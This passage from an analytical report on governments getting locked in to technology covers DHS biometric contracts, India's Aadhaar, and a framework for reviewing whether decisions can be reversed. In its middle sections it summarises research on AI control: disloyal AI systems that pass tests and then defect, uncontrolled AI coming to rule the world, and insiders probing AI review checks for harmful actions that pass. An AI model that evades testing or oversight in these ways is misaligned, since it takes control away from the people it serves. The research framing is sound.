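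Agencies do move off old systems, but slowly. By February 2025, they had finished modernising 28 of the 65 systems they had identified in 2019 as most in need of it. Even a complete plan does not guarantee that an agency will move off a system. The department's plan for its biometric system was one of only three complete plans among the 11 systems that GAO considered most urgent in 2025.

### The Thales contract

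In September 2026 the department gave Thales DIS USA an $11.2 million contract, without competition, to maintain fingerprint-matching technology associated with both IDENT and HART. According to Biometric Update, the department admitted in its written justification that it lacks the source code, technical documentation, interfaces and intellectual property rights that another company would need to maintain or modify the software. Fourteen companies had responded to the department's market research, but it concluded that none could support the installed Thales software on its own.

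The sum is small next to IDENT's running costs, but the contract shows that moving from IDENT to HART will not by itself end the department's dependence on Thales. The department's conclusion was also about who could maintain its existing software. It is a separate question whether one of the fourteen could supply a different matcher, and what it would cost to move hundreds of millions of records to it. The answer would show whether the department is locked in to Thales or has only put off an expensive purchase.

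General Dynamics, like Thales, has faced little competition for this work. It was the only bidder for a three-year, $386.3 million contract to run the department's biometric infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *$386M US biometric ID management contract goes to defense contractor*. A federal notice, *DHS/OBIM IDENT* (2024), records another order for IDENT support, from December 2023, which the department justified by saying that only one source could supply it.

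The department's information-sharing network contains pages that its users customised over 15 to 20 years, and some of these grew into working applications. Their original developers have left, so the contractor modernising the network has had to work out what the applications were meant to do. Owning the source code would not have been enough to avoid this problem. Biometric Update reports that the department extended the contract by three months after technical and migration difficulties. This kind of dependence can persist even when every contract is competed fairly, because no supplier has the missing knowledge.

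Delay can also be expensive. The department was slow to leave its old telephone and data contracts, and its monthly charges under them rose from about $5.9 million in February 2025 to $16.9 million in March. GAO attributed the increase to higher prices for old technology. Officials had been reluctant to drop poor suppliers because the alternatives might be no better.

### Who else uses the data

A government that wanted to narrow the use of a central database would first need to know whose records it holds and who receives them. In 2023 the department's privacy assessment for HART did not fully describe the people whose data the system would store or the partners who would share it, and the department had no reliable list of its data-sharing agreements. GAO also found no assurance that partners supplying data would dispose of it on schedule. The department had fully met five of the 12 privacy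 requirements that GAO checked. It accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, and Biometric Update reports that the department carried out several of them in the 2026 budget year.

These gaps would make it hard to carry out a political decision to cut the system back. A new administration could order the department to delete one group's records, but it could not be sure that the order had reached every agency with copies. The Pentagon faced a milder version of this problem when it had to find out where its contractors were using Claude.

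Congress gave HART another $25 million in a spending bill, but the bill's language reflected unease about proposals to consolidate control of biometric systems, according to Biometric Update. In October 2025 the department dissolved the office that supervised its major purchases, then restored at least part of it in May 2026.

Central purchasing can spread a dependency just as central records can. In February 2026 the department signed a five-year agreement, worth up to $1 billion, that lets any of its agencies buy Palantir's software. It justified the choice partly with research on 42 vendors that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had done for its own needs. By September the department's cybersecurity agency had placed a $32.1 million order. A shared agreement saves each agency from running its own procurement, but it also removes a point at which the agency might have chosen a different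 supplier.

### Aadhaar and the Supreme Court

India's Aadhaar scheme gives each resident who enrols a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph in a central database. More than a billion people have enrolled. To check someone's identity, an office can send the number and a fresh fingerprint to the Unique Identification Authority of India, which compares the print with the one on file and replies yes or no. This saves the office from keeping its own fingerprint records but makes every such check depend on the central database working.

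In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar scheme by four votes to one. The government could still require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax, but could no longer make people link it to their bank accounts and phone numbers. The Court also struck down the provision that private companies had relied on to use the scheme. In 2019 Parliament amended the law so that banks and phone companies could use Aadhaar again for customers who volunteered it.

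The Court could end an organization's use of Aadhaar if the organization had another way to do its job. Banks, for example, had opened accounts for decades using other documents. Ending Aadhaar in welfare would have been much harder, since the offices would have immediately needed a new way to check claimants. The judges upheld the welfare rules partly because they accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in getting benefits to the right people.

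The ruling also left the fingerprints in the database. Parliament could therefore allow a banned use again by changing a few clauses, without enrolling anyone again. As with France's camera software, opponents who win once have to win again each time someone proposes a new law. Parliament's requirement that customers volunteer does limit the use, but it protects people less if the alternative is slow or their bank discourages it.

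### The case for a central database

A central database can do some things better than separate ones. If a consulate and a border post keep separate fingerprint records, a person refused by one can try the other under a new name. Operators of a central system can also fix a security weakness once for everyone. The Department of Homeland Security expects HART to handle more searches, store more data and work better with other agencies' systems, besides the savings of $2 million a month. People without birth certificates or other papers may gain the most, because they can get a usable identity with a fingerprint.

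The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested the usual argument for biometric checks in welfare, that they stop others from collecting a claimant's benefits. They ran a large randomised trial of fingerprint checks on people collecting subsidised food in the Indian state of Jharkhand. The checks alone did not reduce theft from the programme, and recipients who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number lost about a tenth of their benefits. When the state later began using records from the checks to decide how much grain to send to each shop, theft fell considerably, but so did the benefits that people received.

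This partly supports both sides. The savings on fraud were real, but they came from how officials used the data, not from the fingerprint check itself. Legitimate recipients also bore part of the cost. The trial covered one programme in one state, and better arrangements for people whose checks fail might have avoided some of the harm. Centralisation makes those arrangements more important, because a person whose fingerprint the system cannot match may lose access to every service that relies on the same record.

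### A model of what a new government inherits

Every government that builds a system like this leaves it to a successor. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models what a successor with bad intentions could do with an administration that runs on AI. The paper is mainly about language models that summarise cases, draft decisions and justify them. These models are much more flexible than a fingerprint matcher.

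One of Peterson's examples is an executive who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, the executive would have to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively, and any of them might refuse or leak the plan. If the agency uses a language model to review cases, loyal officials can revise a submission until it passes, so they need less help from anyone who might object.

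The model has three stages. First, laws and long-term investment set the safeguards. Next, institutions acting in good faith decide how much official business to run through AI and how far to standardise the checks on it. They are under pressure to make administration cheaper and faster. Then a new executive takes over, with a fixed probability of being autocratic.

The checks either pass a proposed action or flag it, and Peterson calls the boundary between the two the "alignment surface". Law never settles every case in advance, so some harmful actions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal, and these can pass. An autocrat can break the law openly or look for harmful actions that pass. Standardised checks make open lawbreaking easier to catch because they leave clear records. But they also treat similar submissions alike, so insiders can learn from each attempt.

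In the simplest version, the chance that an autocrat finds at least one harmful action that passes is

1 − (1 − q)^(M × N)

where N is the number of places where AI-assisted decisions are made, M is the number of attempts the autocrat can make at each, and q is the chance that any one attempt passes, can do serious damage and stays in force long enough to do it. Safeguards can reduce M by limiting access, or q by separating the people who review actions from those who carry them out and by letting courts reverse harmful actions quickly.

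The table shows the autocrat's chance of success if q is one in a thousand, under weaker safeguards that allow 20 attempts at each place and stronger ones that allow 10.

| Places where AI-assisted decisions are made | 20 attempts at each | 10 attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 86% | 63% |

With 20 attempts allowed, the risk rises from 18% to 86% as the administration expands, even though the safeguards stay the same. To keep the risk at 18%, the government would have to cut the attempts to two. Fixed safeguards therefore protect less as AI-run administration grows. Peterson argues that safeguards will often lag behind this growth, because the savings from AI arrive quickly while independent reviewers need laws, staff and money.

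For most of the results, Peterson replaces this search with a smoother formula that also includes open lawbreaking. The total chance that an autocrat succeeds in escaping democratic constraints is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^−(μ₀ + ηxs)

F₀ is the chance of succeeding by open lawbreaking, and μ₀ is the risk from lawful-looking abuse without the AI system. The scale of AI use is x, the degree of standardisation is s, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit scale and standardisation together. Because η multiplies both x and s, a safeguard that lowers η helps more in a large, standardised administration than in a small one.

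Scale and standardisation tend to rise together. Human reviewers can examine only so many doubtful cases, so an agency that sends more work through AI has to settle more of them by fixed rules. At first this may reduce the total risk by exposing blatant abuses. Later rounds catch fewer new abuses, while insiders continue to benefit from more predictable checks. More standardisation raises the total risk once

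(1 − F₀) × ηx > the fall in F₀ per unit of extra standardisation

Suppose F₀ is 10% and ηx is 0.2, so the left side is 0.18. If raising s by a tenth cuts open abuse by three percentage points, the right side is 0.3 and the change is worth making. If it cuts open abuse by only one point, the right side is 0.1 and the change makes abuse more likely overall.

A later democratic government may repair only part of this. It inherits working services and would have to pay to restructure them, so it may stop once further repairs cost more than they seem worth, even if the risk is still higher than it would have chosen at the start. In Peterson's model, records reduce risk when they help outside overseers, and the added danger arises because insiders can reuse whatever has passed before. Peterson does not conclude that governments should keep fewer records.

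### How far the model can be trusted

The main results depend heavily on the assumptions. Peterson assumes that standardisation makes each attempt at lawful-looking abuse more likely to succeed, so abuse predictably becomes more likely as standardisation increases. The assumption is plausible, but clearer rules can also shrink the grey area in which such abuse takes place. Peterson accepts that if the grey area shrinks fast enough, the later danger from standardisation can disappear. Only evidence from real agencies could show which effect is larger.

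The model also treats each decision point as separate. Agencies share software and review rules, so a trick that works in one may work in many, and the formula may therefore understate the danger of expansion. Human officials also complicate the comparison. They can resist an unlawful order, but a leader may also find a few who are willing to carry it out, and traditional agencies have done great harm without any AI. Peterson also assumes that institutions care at least partly about what happens after they leave office, but a government that expects to benefit from the weaknesses itself would have less reason to invest in safeguards.

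The model does not estimate η or the probability of an autocratic successor for any real country, so a ministry cannot use it to determine whether its own system has become too large. The model is useful for identifying which safeguards to strengthen before expanding a system.

It also applies only partly to identity databases. Peterson expects the danger to be greatest where AI is built into important approvals, and smaller where it only advises or where few people can see how the checks respond. An official has little room to negotiate with a matcher that reports whether two fingerprints belong to the same person. The risk of abuse comes more from whom officials search for and what they do with a match. The argument about fixed safeguards applies better, because each new group of people or partner agency makes the database more useful to a hostile government. In 2023 HART had yet to fully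 meet seven privacy requirements, and the department was already planning to add capabilities after the first stage.

Peterson suggests two tests of the theory. If the theory is right, then after a change of executive, contested actions would survive review more often at agencies with more automation and more widely reused review rules than at similar agencies with less. After a crisis, governments would only partly scale back the AI systems they adopted during it, especially where those systems had grown large.

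## Whether more capable AI strengthens or weakens lock-in

People still did much of the work in the cases so far. French operators decided whether a camera alert mattered, and Pentagon staff who wanted to keep Claude could be slow to remove it. More capable AI could strengthen lock-in by taking over such work, leaving fewer people who can refuse or obstruct a government's orders. It could also weaken lock-in by writing replacement software quickly, which would make suppliers easier to leave. These two effects may not apply to the same decisions.

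### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues make the most far-reaching argument that AI strengthens lock-in. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and argue that people could then build an institution that keeps the same goals for millions of years. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would.

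The institution first has to preserve its goals. Written texts do this poorly. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind, either an AI system that had studied the founders' wishes in detail or a digital copy of a founder's brain, and restart it whenever a hard case came up.

Digital error correction can make the decay of stored data almost irrelevant. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error falls to about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep some of them far apart so that one disaster could not destroy them all.

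The institution then replaces its staff with AI systems. Human officials have goals of their own, and many governments have fallen because their soldiers launched a coup or declined to stop one. AI systems that shared the institution's goals would do neither. But they would have to keep learning about the world, which might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting them to a version that has passed thorough tests, and having copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers.

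The last requirement is that no outsider is strong enough to intervene. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore consider an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, and argue that it could keep this power by using AI to watch everyone else. In 2022, it cost roughly $10 an hour to rent about as much computing power as a human brain uses. They expected the price to fall and economies to grow, so that even one AI guard per person would take up only a small part of what the economy could produce.

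| Premise | Kind | View of Finnveden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An institution can store complex goals without loss | Technical | Solid |
| AI systems will pursue those goals and go on doing so | Technical | Somewhat less certain |
| An institution with uncontested power can keep it | Mostly technical | Solid |
| Someone gains uncontested power | Political | Assumed |
| Whoever has that power wants to fix its goals permanently | Political | Possible, discussed briefly |

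The second premise is the weakest of the technical ones. Majority votes remove random errors but not shared faults, and copies of one model are likely to share faults. Tests can also miss disloyalty, because a disloyal system could behave well until it encountered a situation that is easy for it to recognise and hard for testers to simulate. Finnveden and colleagues would also supervise systems in unfamiliar situations and use tools that read a system's internal computations, but they are unsure how readable future systems will be.

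If all this failed, the institution could avoid anything that might change its goals, even if that meant halting technological progress. A state with rivals could not do that for long without falling behind. The slow and expensive methods of controlling AI that Finnveden and colleagues would allow are likewise practical only if nobody else can deploy a faster system. The least certain technical premise therefore depends on the political premise that somebody has already gained uncontested power. No state has such power today, and Finnveden and colleagues think that reaching agreement with others would be a much larger obstacle than the cost.

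Failure to control AI could also lead to lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people kept building more capable systems without learning to control them, those systems would probably end up ruling the world.

The argument requires far weaker assumptions over ten years. Ordinary paper records will preserve a government's goals for a decade, and a government can stay in power at home without dominating the world, though it does need people to carry out its orders.

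### Security forces that cannot refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a state could stop needing its citizens without anyone planning it. Governments adopt AI because it makes administration cheaper and because rival states are adopting it. They are also drawn to AI systems because the ones they can control do not take bribes, build up their own power or object on grounds of conscience. Each step in this adoption makes the state less dependent on its citizens, who have until now supplied its taxes, officials and soldiers.

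The police, the intelligence services and the army restrain a government in two ways. It cannot treat them, or the people they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individuals and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation weakens both restraints, and that better surveillance could let the government stop protests before they grew large enough to matter. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to interpret existing laws and recommend new ones.

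The historical evidence offered for this argument comes from states that live on oil revenue or other income from abroad. Such states depend less on taxpayers and can become less responsive to them. This evidence supports the part of the argument about taxes better than the part about refusing orders, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and police. No past state provides a good test of what happens when a government no longer needs them.

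AI could reduce the number of people whose agreement a state needs well before machines can replace police officers on the street. Arrests depend on earlier work, such as reviewing camera footage, reading intercepted messages or picking out suspects, and AI can already do parts of it. The French law on camera software kept a human operator between the alert and any decision. If a later law removed the operator, the state would need fewer people to agree to its actions, even if humans still made the arrests.

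But officials can also obstruct an elected government. The Pentagon staff who delayed the removal of Claude were resisting a presidential order, though a court later found the order unlawful. An AI workforce that obeyed whoever legally held office could carry out a new government's reversals faster than a reluctant civil service. Finnveden and colleagues likewise say that an institution able to prevent revolutions could still let people change it by voting.

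So the effect depends on whose instructions the AI follows and who can change that. If control passes automatically to the winner of an election, automation may make a policy easier to reverse. If the incumbent keeps control until choosing to hand it over, a leader who refuses to leave office has a workforce that will keep following orders. Kulveit and colleagues have the better argument in the second case, where refusal by human staff would matter most.

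AI might also affect what voters want to change. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and Chugh propose that chatbots learn people's existing beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from the beliefs they have reinforced. They tested this idea in simulations and in data on real use of OpenAI's GPT models, where they found sudden and lasting falls in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out. This fits their hypothesis, but a new version changes many things at once, so the timing alone cannot show that this loop caused the falls.

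### Dependence through lost skill

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that heavy reliance on AI is already eroding people's skills and their ability to manage without it. They say this leaves individuals, societies and whole countries vulnerable if a conflict or technical failure cuts off the service. They argue from "detailed scenarios", and their abstract reports no measurements.

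*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12 and then lost it without warning. On the last three, this group answered 57% correctly, compared with 74% for people who had never had the assistant. It also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11% for the other group.

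Part of that gap probably came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the assistant helped weak participants pass. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the unassisted group but only 3% of the assisted one. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken before the assistant became available. The gap fell to six percentage points, 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse after losing the assistant.

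How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the unassisted group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so differences between them may partly explain the results. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes. That is long enough to show that people practise less and give up sooner, but not that an experienced caseworker forgets how to decide a claim.

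Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe a medical study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during bowel examinations. In the three months before an AI detection tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool. The tool was assigned at random among the later patients, but the comparison with earlier patients was not randomized, so some other change between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

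Together, these results make some loss of skill plausible, but they don't show how large it would become over years or whether retraining would quickly undo it. The loss would matter most to a public authority that wanted to stop using AI altogether. A benefits office whose staff can no longer assess claims can still switch models, but it cannot easily go back to assessing claims itself.

This could happen even before AI does the work well. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to train fewer people for tasks they think AI will soon take over. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Communications of the ACM that people should still keep certain skills, such as checking a calculation. An office whose staff kept practicing the work could go back to doing it without AI, but it would give up some of the savings that led it to adopt AI.

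### Exchangeable models and cheaper software

The opposite argument is that more capable AI weakens lock-in by making it easier to switch models. Many language models take text from a program and return text. If an agency puts a common interface between its own software and the model, it can send the same request to a different company's model without rewriting everything else. More capable models should make switching easier if several of them can do the same job well. But the new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the agency still has to test and adjust what it has built, as the Pentagon's contractors found.

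A recent shutdown illustrates both points. A US national-security order led Anthropic to disable two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Blockchain Commons, which argues for computing that users control, called the immediate disruption minor because the models were only days old and Anthropic's other models still worked. Customers had had little time to build anything around the two models. The order was also the sort of interruption that Kim and colleagues worry about. An agency whose alternatives all come from one company or one country would remain exposed to a wider interruption.

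AI can also rewrite software. Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript code, had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, in the programming language Zig. Many of its crashes came from memory-management mistakes that another language, Rust, catches before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), says the choice of language had until very recently been "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun. He estimates that rewriting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, so he would never have done it.

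Sumner had Claude translate the old code in 11 days. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern, and had the rules written down. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448. At least two other copies checked the work of each copy that wrote code, seeing only the changes and not the reasons for them. The first full version did not work. Claude fixed about 16,000 compilation errors, then the failures in Bun's test suite. At Anthropic's list prices, this work would cost about $165,000.

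The saving in time was larger than the saving in money. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure), doing the job by hand would have cost $600,000, a little under four times as much, and taken about 33 times as long. A government that must leave a supplier before a contract ends might value the time saved more than the money.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a version of Fable 5 that the company had not yet released. The estimate for doing the work by hand is his own. But he says that Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, found a version number in his own copy of Claude Code that supports this. Sumner also lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all of which his team has fixed.

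### What translating code leaves undone

Bun was unusually well suited to being translated into another programming language by AI. Sumner had all the source code and knew it well because he wrote the first version. He also had a test suite that made more than a million checks and worked whichever language Bun was in, so Claude could quickly check whether a change was wrong. The US Department of Homeland Security does not have the source code for its Thales fingerprint matcher, so AI cannot translate it, though AI could help a competitor write a new one.

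Unlike Bun, a benefits or health system also holds people's records. An authority that replaces one has to move data that may be incomplete or contradictory, and someone has to decide which version is right. A fault in a benefits system can stop someone's rent money, which is worse than a developer's program crashing until Bun's next update. So it is reasonable to run the old and new systems side by side for months, even if AI wrote the new one in two weeks.

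The new system must also pass security reviews, and faster programming could make these the slowest part of a switch. The change to Bun added more than a million lines. Sumner read many of them but relied largely on the tests and on copies of Claude to check the rest. An office that approves software for classified networks may not accept one copy of a model reviewing another's work. Staff also have to learn the new system. Sumner's team found the new code familiar because Claude had kept the old structure, but moving to a different supplier's product would usually change the screens and procedures that staff know.

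Migration is only one stage of an exit. If AI cut it from six months to one in the assumed 27-month exit for the NHS, leaving would still take 22 months. The NHS could save more time by building the replacement itself, since it would avoid much of the procurement. Britain's housing ministry left Palantir by moving to its own system, and cheaper programming should make that option realistic for more public bodies.

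They would still need people who understand what the AI has written. Sumner's team could maintain the new code because it knew the old code. A ministry that accepted several hundred thousand lines of code that none of its staff could follow would depend on an AI company instead of a software company. That would still be some improvement, because the finished program would keep running if the model became unavailable, and another model might be able to repair it. But existing suppliers can use the same tools to add features and connect more of an authority's work to their products.

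### Likely effects on the four kinds of decision

None of this evidence measures how AI changes a government's ability to reverse its decisions, so the likely effects on each kind of decision can only be inferred.

More capable AI should make technology dependency easier to escape where rewriting software is the main obstacle and the authority controls its code and data. A supplier that knows its customer could leave cheaply also has a reason to charge less, so the authority may benefit without leaving. But these authorities may come to rely more on AI in general as their staff lose practice at doing the work themselves. Changing suppliers could then be easier than going back to working without AI.

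Cheaper software makes it easier both to centralise records by joining databases and to separate the databases again. Joining is more likely, because officials who want shared records can usually start using them as soon as the systems connect. If a later government wanted to separate the databases, AI might help it find the copies, but the offices using the shared records would still have reasons to object.

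Surveillance is the clearest case in which more capable AI could make reversal harder. The French camera software was already cheap and easy to switch off, so cheaper programming would do little to help its opponents. More accurate software would make the cameras more useful to the police, who would need fewer people to watch them. It could also help a government identify and intimidate the journalists and campaigners who might persuade voters to end the programme.

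A sunset clause on emergency powers removes the legal authority to give an order, and officials who refuse to act without that authority help enforce the clause. If software carries out the order instead, the clause will protect people only if a court or another body outside the government can stop the software.

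## What the cases share, and how to judge whether a decision can be reversed

The table compares ten of the decisions described so far. It gives the actual time and cost of exit or, where nobody has left yet, what officials expect. Some entries in the last column are matters of judgement.

| Decision | Who could reverse it | Time and cost of exit | If nobody acts at expiry | Correction mechanisms weakened? |
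|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | President, defense secretary | At least seven months; cost unpublished | Two-year agreement ends | Not by the purchase |
| Palantir in Homes for Ukraine | Housing ministry | Done by September 2025; cost of replacement unpublished | Contract ends | No |
| Palantir in the NHS | Health ministers | One to three years; cost unpublished | Contract ends, with no replacement ready | No |
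| French camera software | Parliament | Immediate; almost free | Power ends | No sign of it |
| US national emergencies | President; Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto | Immediate | Emergency ends | Yes, Congress can no longer end one by simple majority |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | Ministers, House of Commons | 21 days after a vote | Most powers end after two years | No, but MPs had to reject all the powers or none |
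| Section 702 | Congress | Up to a year after expiry | Power ends, but existing court orders continue | Partly, as the government has kept a court ruling secret |
| TraceTogether | Government, parliament | Closed after three years, with nearly all data deleted | Carries on until the government closes it | No |
| IDENT fingerprint database | Homeland Security, Congress | Ten years so far; $2.9 billion planned | Old system carries on | Partly, as the department had no reliable list of who receives the data |
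| Aadhaar | Parliament; Supreme Court in part | Short for banks, unknown for welfare | Carries on | No |

In every one of these cases, somebody had the legal authority to end the arrangement, so that authority does not show whether a decision is locked in. The Pentagon, the NHS and the Department of Homeland Security each had to replace something that people used every day. Nothing technical prevented France from dropping its camera software, or a president from ending an emergency. Those powers survived because people who wanted them could win another vote or sign another notice. A reviewer who looked only at how hard a system is to replace would rate France's use of the software as one of the safest decisions in the table, yet within a year of its expiry both chambers of parliament voted to bring it back.

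Seven of the ten decisions had an end date. Most of the Coronavirus Act's powers expired on schedule, and the housing ministry stopped using Palantir once it had its own system, but in both cases the government no longer wanted what was expiring. End dates did much less to stop governments that wanted to continue. The longest interruption, in France, lasted at least ten months.

The cost column is nearly empty. Its only large figure is the budget for IDENT's replacement, which does not show how much more it costs to leave than to stay. Public bodies seldom seem to work out this difference until they already want to leave.

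Courts, auditors and journalists wrote about most of these ten cases because somebody was unhappy. The cases are therefore not a random sample, and they can show how lock-in happens but not how common it is.

### Which decisions to review

An authority should review a decision before it becomes harder to undo, and that point often isn't when the authority spends the most money. The cases suggest the following triggers for a review.

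- **Surveillance:** the first authorisation, and any later change that adds a purpose, a place, a group of people or a link to another database. Removing the human operator who stands between an alert and an action also counts.
- **Emergency powers:** each declaration and each renewal, any move to put a temporary power into permanent law, and any safeguard that will expire before the power does.
- **Centralisation:** joining two sets of records, admitting a new partner agency, making enrolment a condition of a service, and closing the separate records that offices could otherwise fall back on.
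- **Technology dependency:** the first contract or free trial, each renewal, a shared purchasing agreement, connecting a model to other software, and cutting the staff who know how to do the work without it.

Renewals deserve as much attention as first purchases, because by then the authority has evidence about how the system performs and who relies on it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), usually known as M-25-22, is the main American rule on how federal agencies buy AI. It covers new contracts and any option to renew or extend an old one that an agency has exercised since the autumn of 2025, but it doesn't specify how early the agency should start reviewing a renewal. Judging by the NHS timetable, the review should begin at least as long before the notice date as the longest plausible exit would take.

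Extensions to new uses are easier to miss because they may not involve a purchase. If a town's cameras already contain software that recognises crowds, an official can switch it on without signing anything. If only large payments triggered a review, nobody would have to review this decision, so the trigger has to be a change in what the system does or whom it affects.

Free trials escape spending limits for the same reason. Palantir's first NHS contract was for £1. M-25-22 applies to contracts that follow a solicitation (a formal invitation to suppliers), so it seems not to cover a trial that a company simply offers. The review of a trial can be short. The authority needs a fixed end date, a copy of its data in a format that another supplier can read, and a written account of how it will provide the service if the trial ends without a purchase.

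Most uses of AI should not need a full review. For example, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once when the president ordered it to, and no one has reported that any service suffered. An authority could reasonably skip the review if it could return to its earlier way of working within a month, no other body relies on the system, and the system gives nobody new power over the public. The one-month limit is arbitrary, but checking whether it could meet that limit will still help an authority that has never thought about how it would go back.

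### The reviewer's questions

No published method seems to test whether a decision is reversible across all four kinds. The questions below come from the cases and from ordinary procurement practice. Nobody has checked whether the answers predict lock-in.

| Question | Evidence the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Who can end this, and by what procedure? | The law or contract, including notice periods and the majority required |
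| What happens the day after expiry if nobody acts? | Terms on transition support, orders that continue to run, and the state of any replacement |
| How long would leaving take, and when must it start? | A dated plan that counts back from expiry, with durations from earlier procurements and migrations |
| How much more would leaving cost than staying? | Quotes from rivals, minus what the authority would spend on upgrades anyway |
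| What could the authority take with it? | A test export that a rival has managed to load, and terms on code, tuned models and know-how |
| Who else depends on it? | Usage logs and a current list of connected systems and data-sharing agreements |
| Could staff do without it, or run a replacement? | A timed exercise without the system, and a list of people with the necessary skills |
| Does it give power over people who could end it? | Search logs that an outside body can inspect, and limits on using the system against journalists, opponents or judges |
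| What result would make the authority stop? | A threshold that officials wrote down before they started, and a way to measure it |

The quality of the evidence matters as much as the answer. A supplier's assurance that a customer can export its data is weaker evidence than a contract term that requires the supplier to allow it, and a completed export is stronger evidence than either. At the Pentagon, a timed exercise without Claude would have revealed the workflows that people had built around it.

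A reviewer should report the worst answers separately instead of adding all the answers up. Good data formats do not compensate for a system that lets ministers find out whom reporters have been talking to, and a cheap exit is no use if nobody has the power to order it. The reviewer should also say whether anything could improve the worst answers before the authority commits itself.

### The questions applied to the NHS extension

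The November 2026 decision to keep Palantir in the NHS until March 2029 is a good test case because much of the evidence is public. Ministers clearly have the authority to leave. What would happen at expiry depends on whether the contract obliges Palantir to provide the bridging support that campaigners describe, so a reviewer would ask to see that clause first. If the clause exists, the NHS has much more time than the published timetable shows.

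The timetable is poor because it allows at most three months to move to a new system. There is no public estimate of how much more it would cost to leave than to stay.

NHS England says it can transfer its data model to a new supplier, but there is no public record of a test in which another company loaded a trust's data and rebuilt its tools. The NHS could run a small test by migrating two hospitals, one that barely uses the platform and one that schedules its operations on it. This would measure the time and cost of switching, which would probably differ greatly between the two.

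The NHS is weak on skills, because the care boards are losing data specialists. The platform does not seem to have weakened anyone who could end the contract. MPs, campaigners and the statistics regulator have publicly criticised the platform, and ministers have had to respond. But no one has published a result that would make the NHS stop using it.

A reviewer would probably conclude that the NHS can leave Palantir, but not by March 2029 under the present plan unless the support clause works in practice. The reviewer could usefully recommend bringing the procurement forward, running the two trial migrations in 2027, and publishing a performance threshold before the bids come in.

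### What an exit is worth

An exit costs money to arrange, and the authority may never use it. Option value is a way of deciding whether it is worth paying for. Suppose an AI system has a 60% chance of working, with a net gain of £100 million over its life if it does. If it fails, an authority that cannot leave loses £120 million. Paying £10 million at the start for an exit, perhaps through data exports, rights to the code and a few trained staff, limits the loss to £20 million.

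| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt without an exit | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | 12 |
| Adopt with an exit and use it promptly | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 − 10 | 42 |
| Adopt with an exit but leave late, losing 95 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 95 − 10 | 12 |
| Adopt with an exit that officials use in only half of failures | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 120) − 10 | 22 |

The exit is worth buying whenever

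chance of failure × reduction in the loss > price of the exit

In the second row the left side is 0.4 × 100 = 40, four times the price. If the authority leaves late, the exit reduces the loss by only 25, so it is worth 0.4 × 25 = 10. That equals its price, so the authority gains nothing by paying for it. The authority may leave late because a procurement started too late, as in the NHS, or because it was slow to discover that the system does not work.

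The last row covers a more political problem, which is that ministers do not like to announce that a project has failed. If they use the exit in only half of the cases where they should, the exit loses half its value, even before its price is subtracted. This is the practical reason to ask whether a project has a stopping threshold, which the French camera experiment never had.

No ministry knows that its system has a 60% chance of working, but it only needs to judge whether the chance of failure is above or below a break-even point. With these losses, the option of a prompt exit is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 10%, and few people would claim to be more than 90% sure that a large government computer project will work. The exit also makes adoption sensible in more cases, because it raises the highest acceptable chance of failure from about 45% to 75%.

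The arithmetic works best for technology dependency, where most of the losses are money. It is a poor guide to surveillance and emergency powers, because at worst the person who should use the exit may be unable to do so when it would be most valuable. Nobody can sensibly put a figure on that loss and weigh it against savings in staff time.

### What American procurement rules cover

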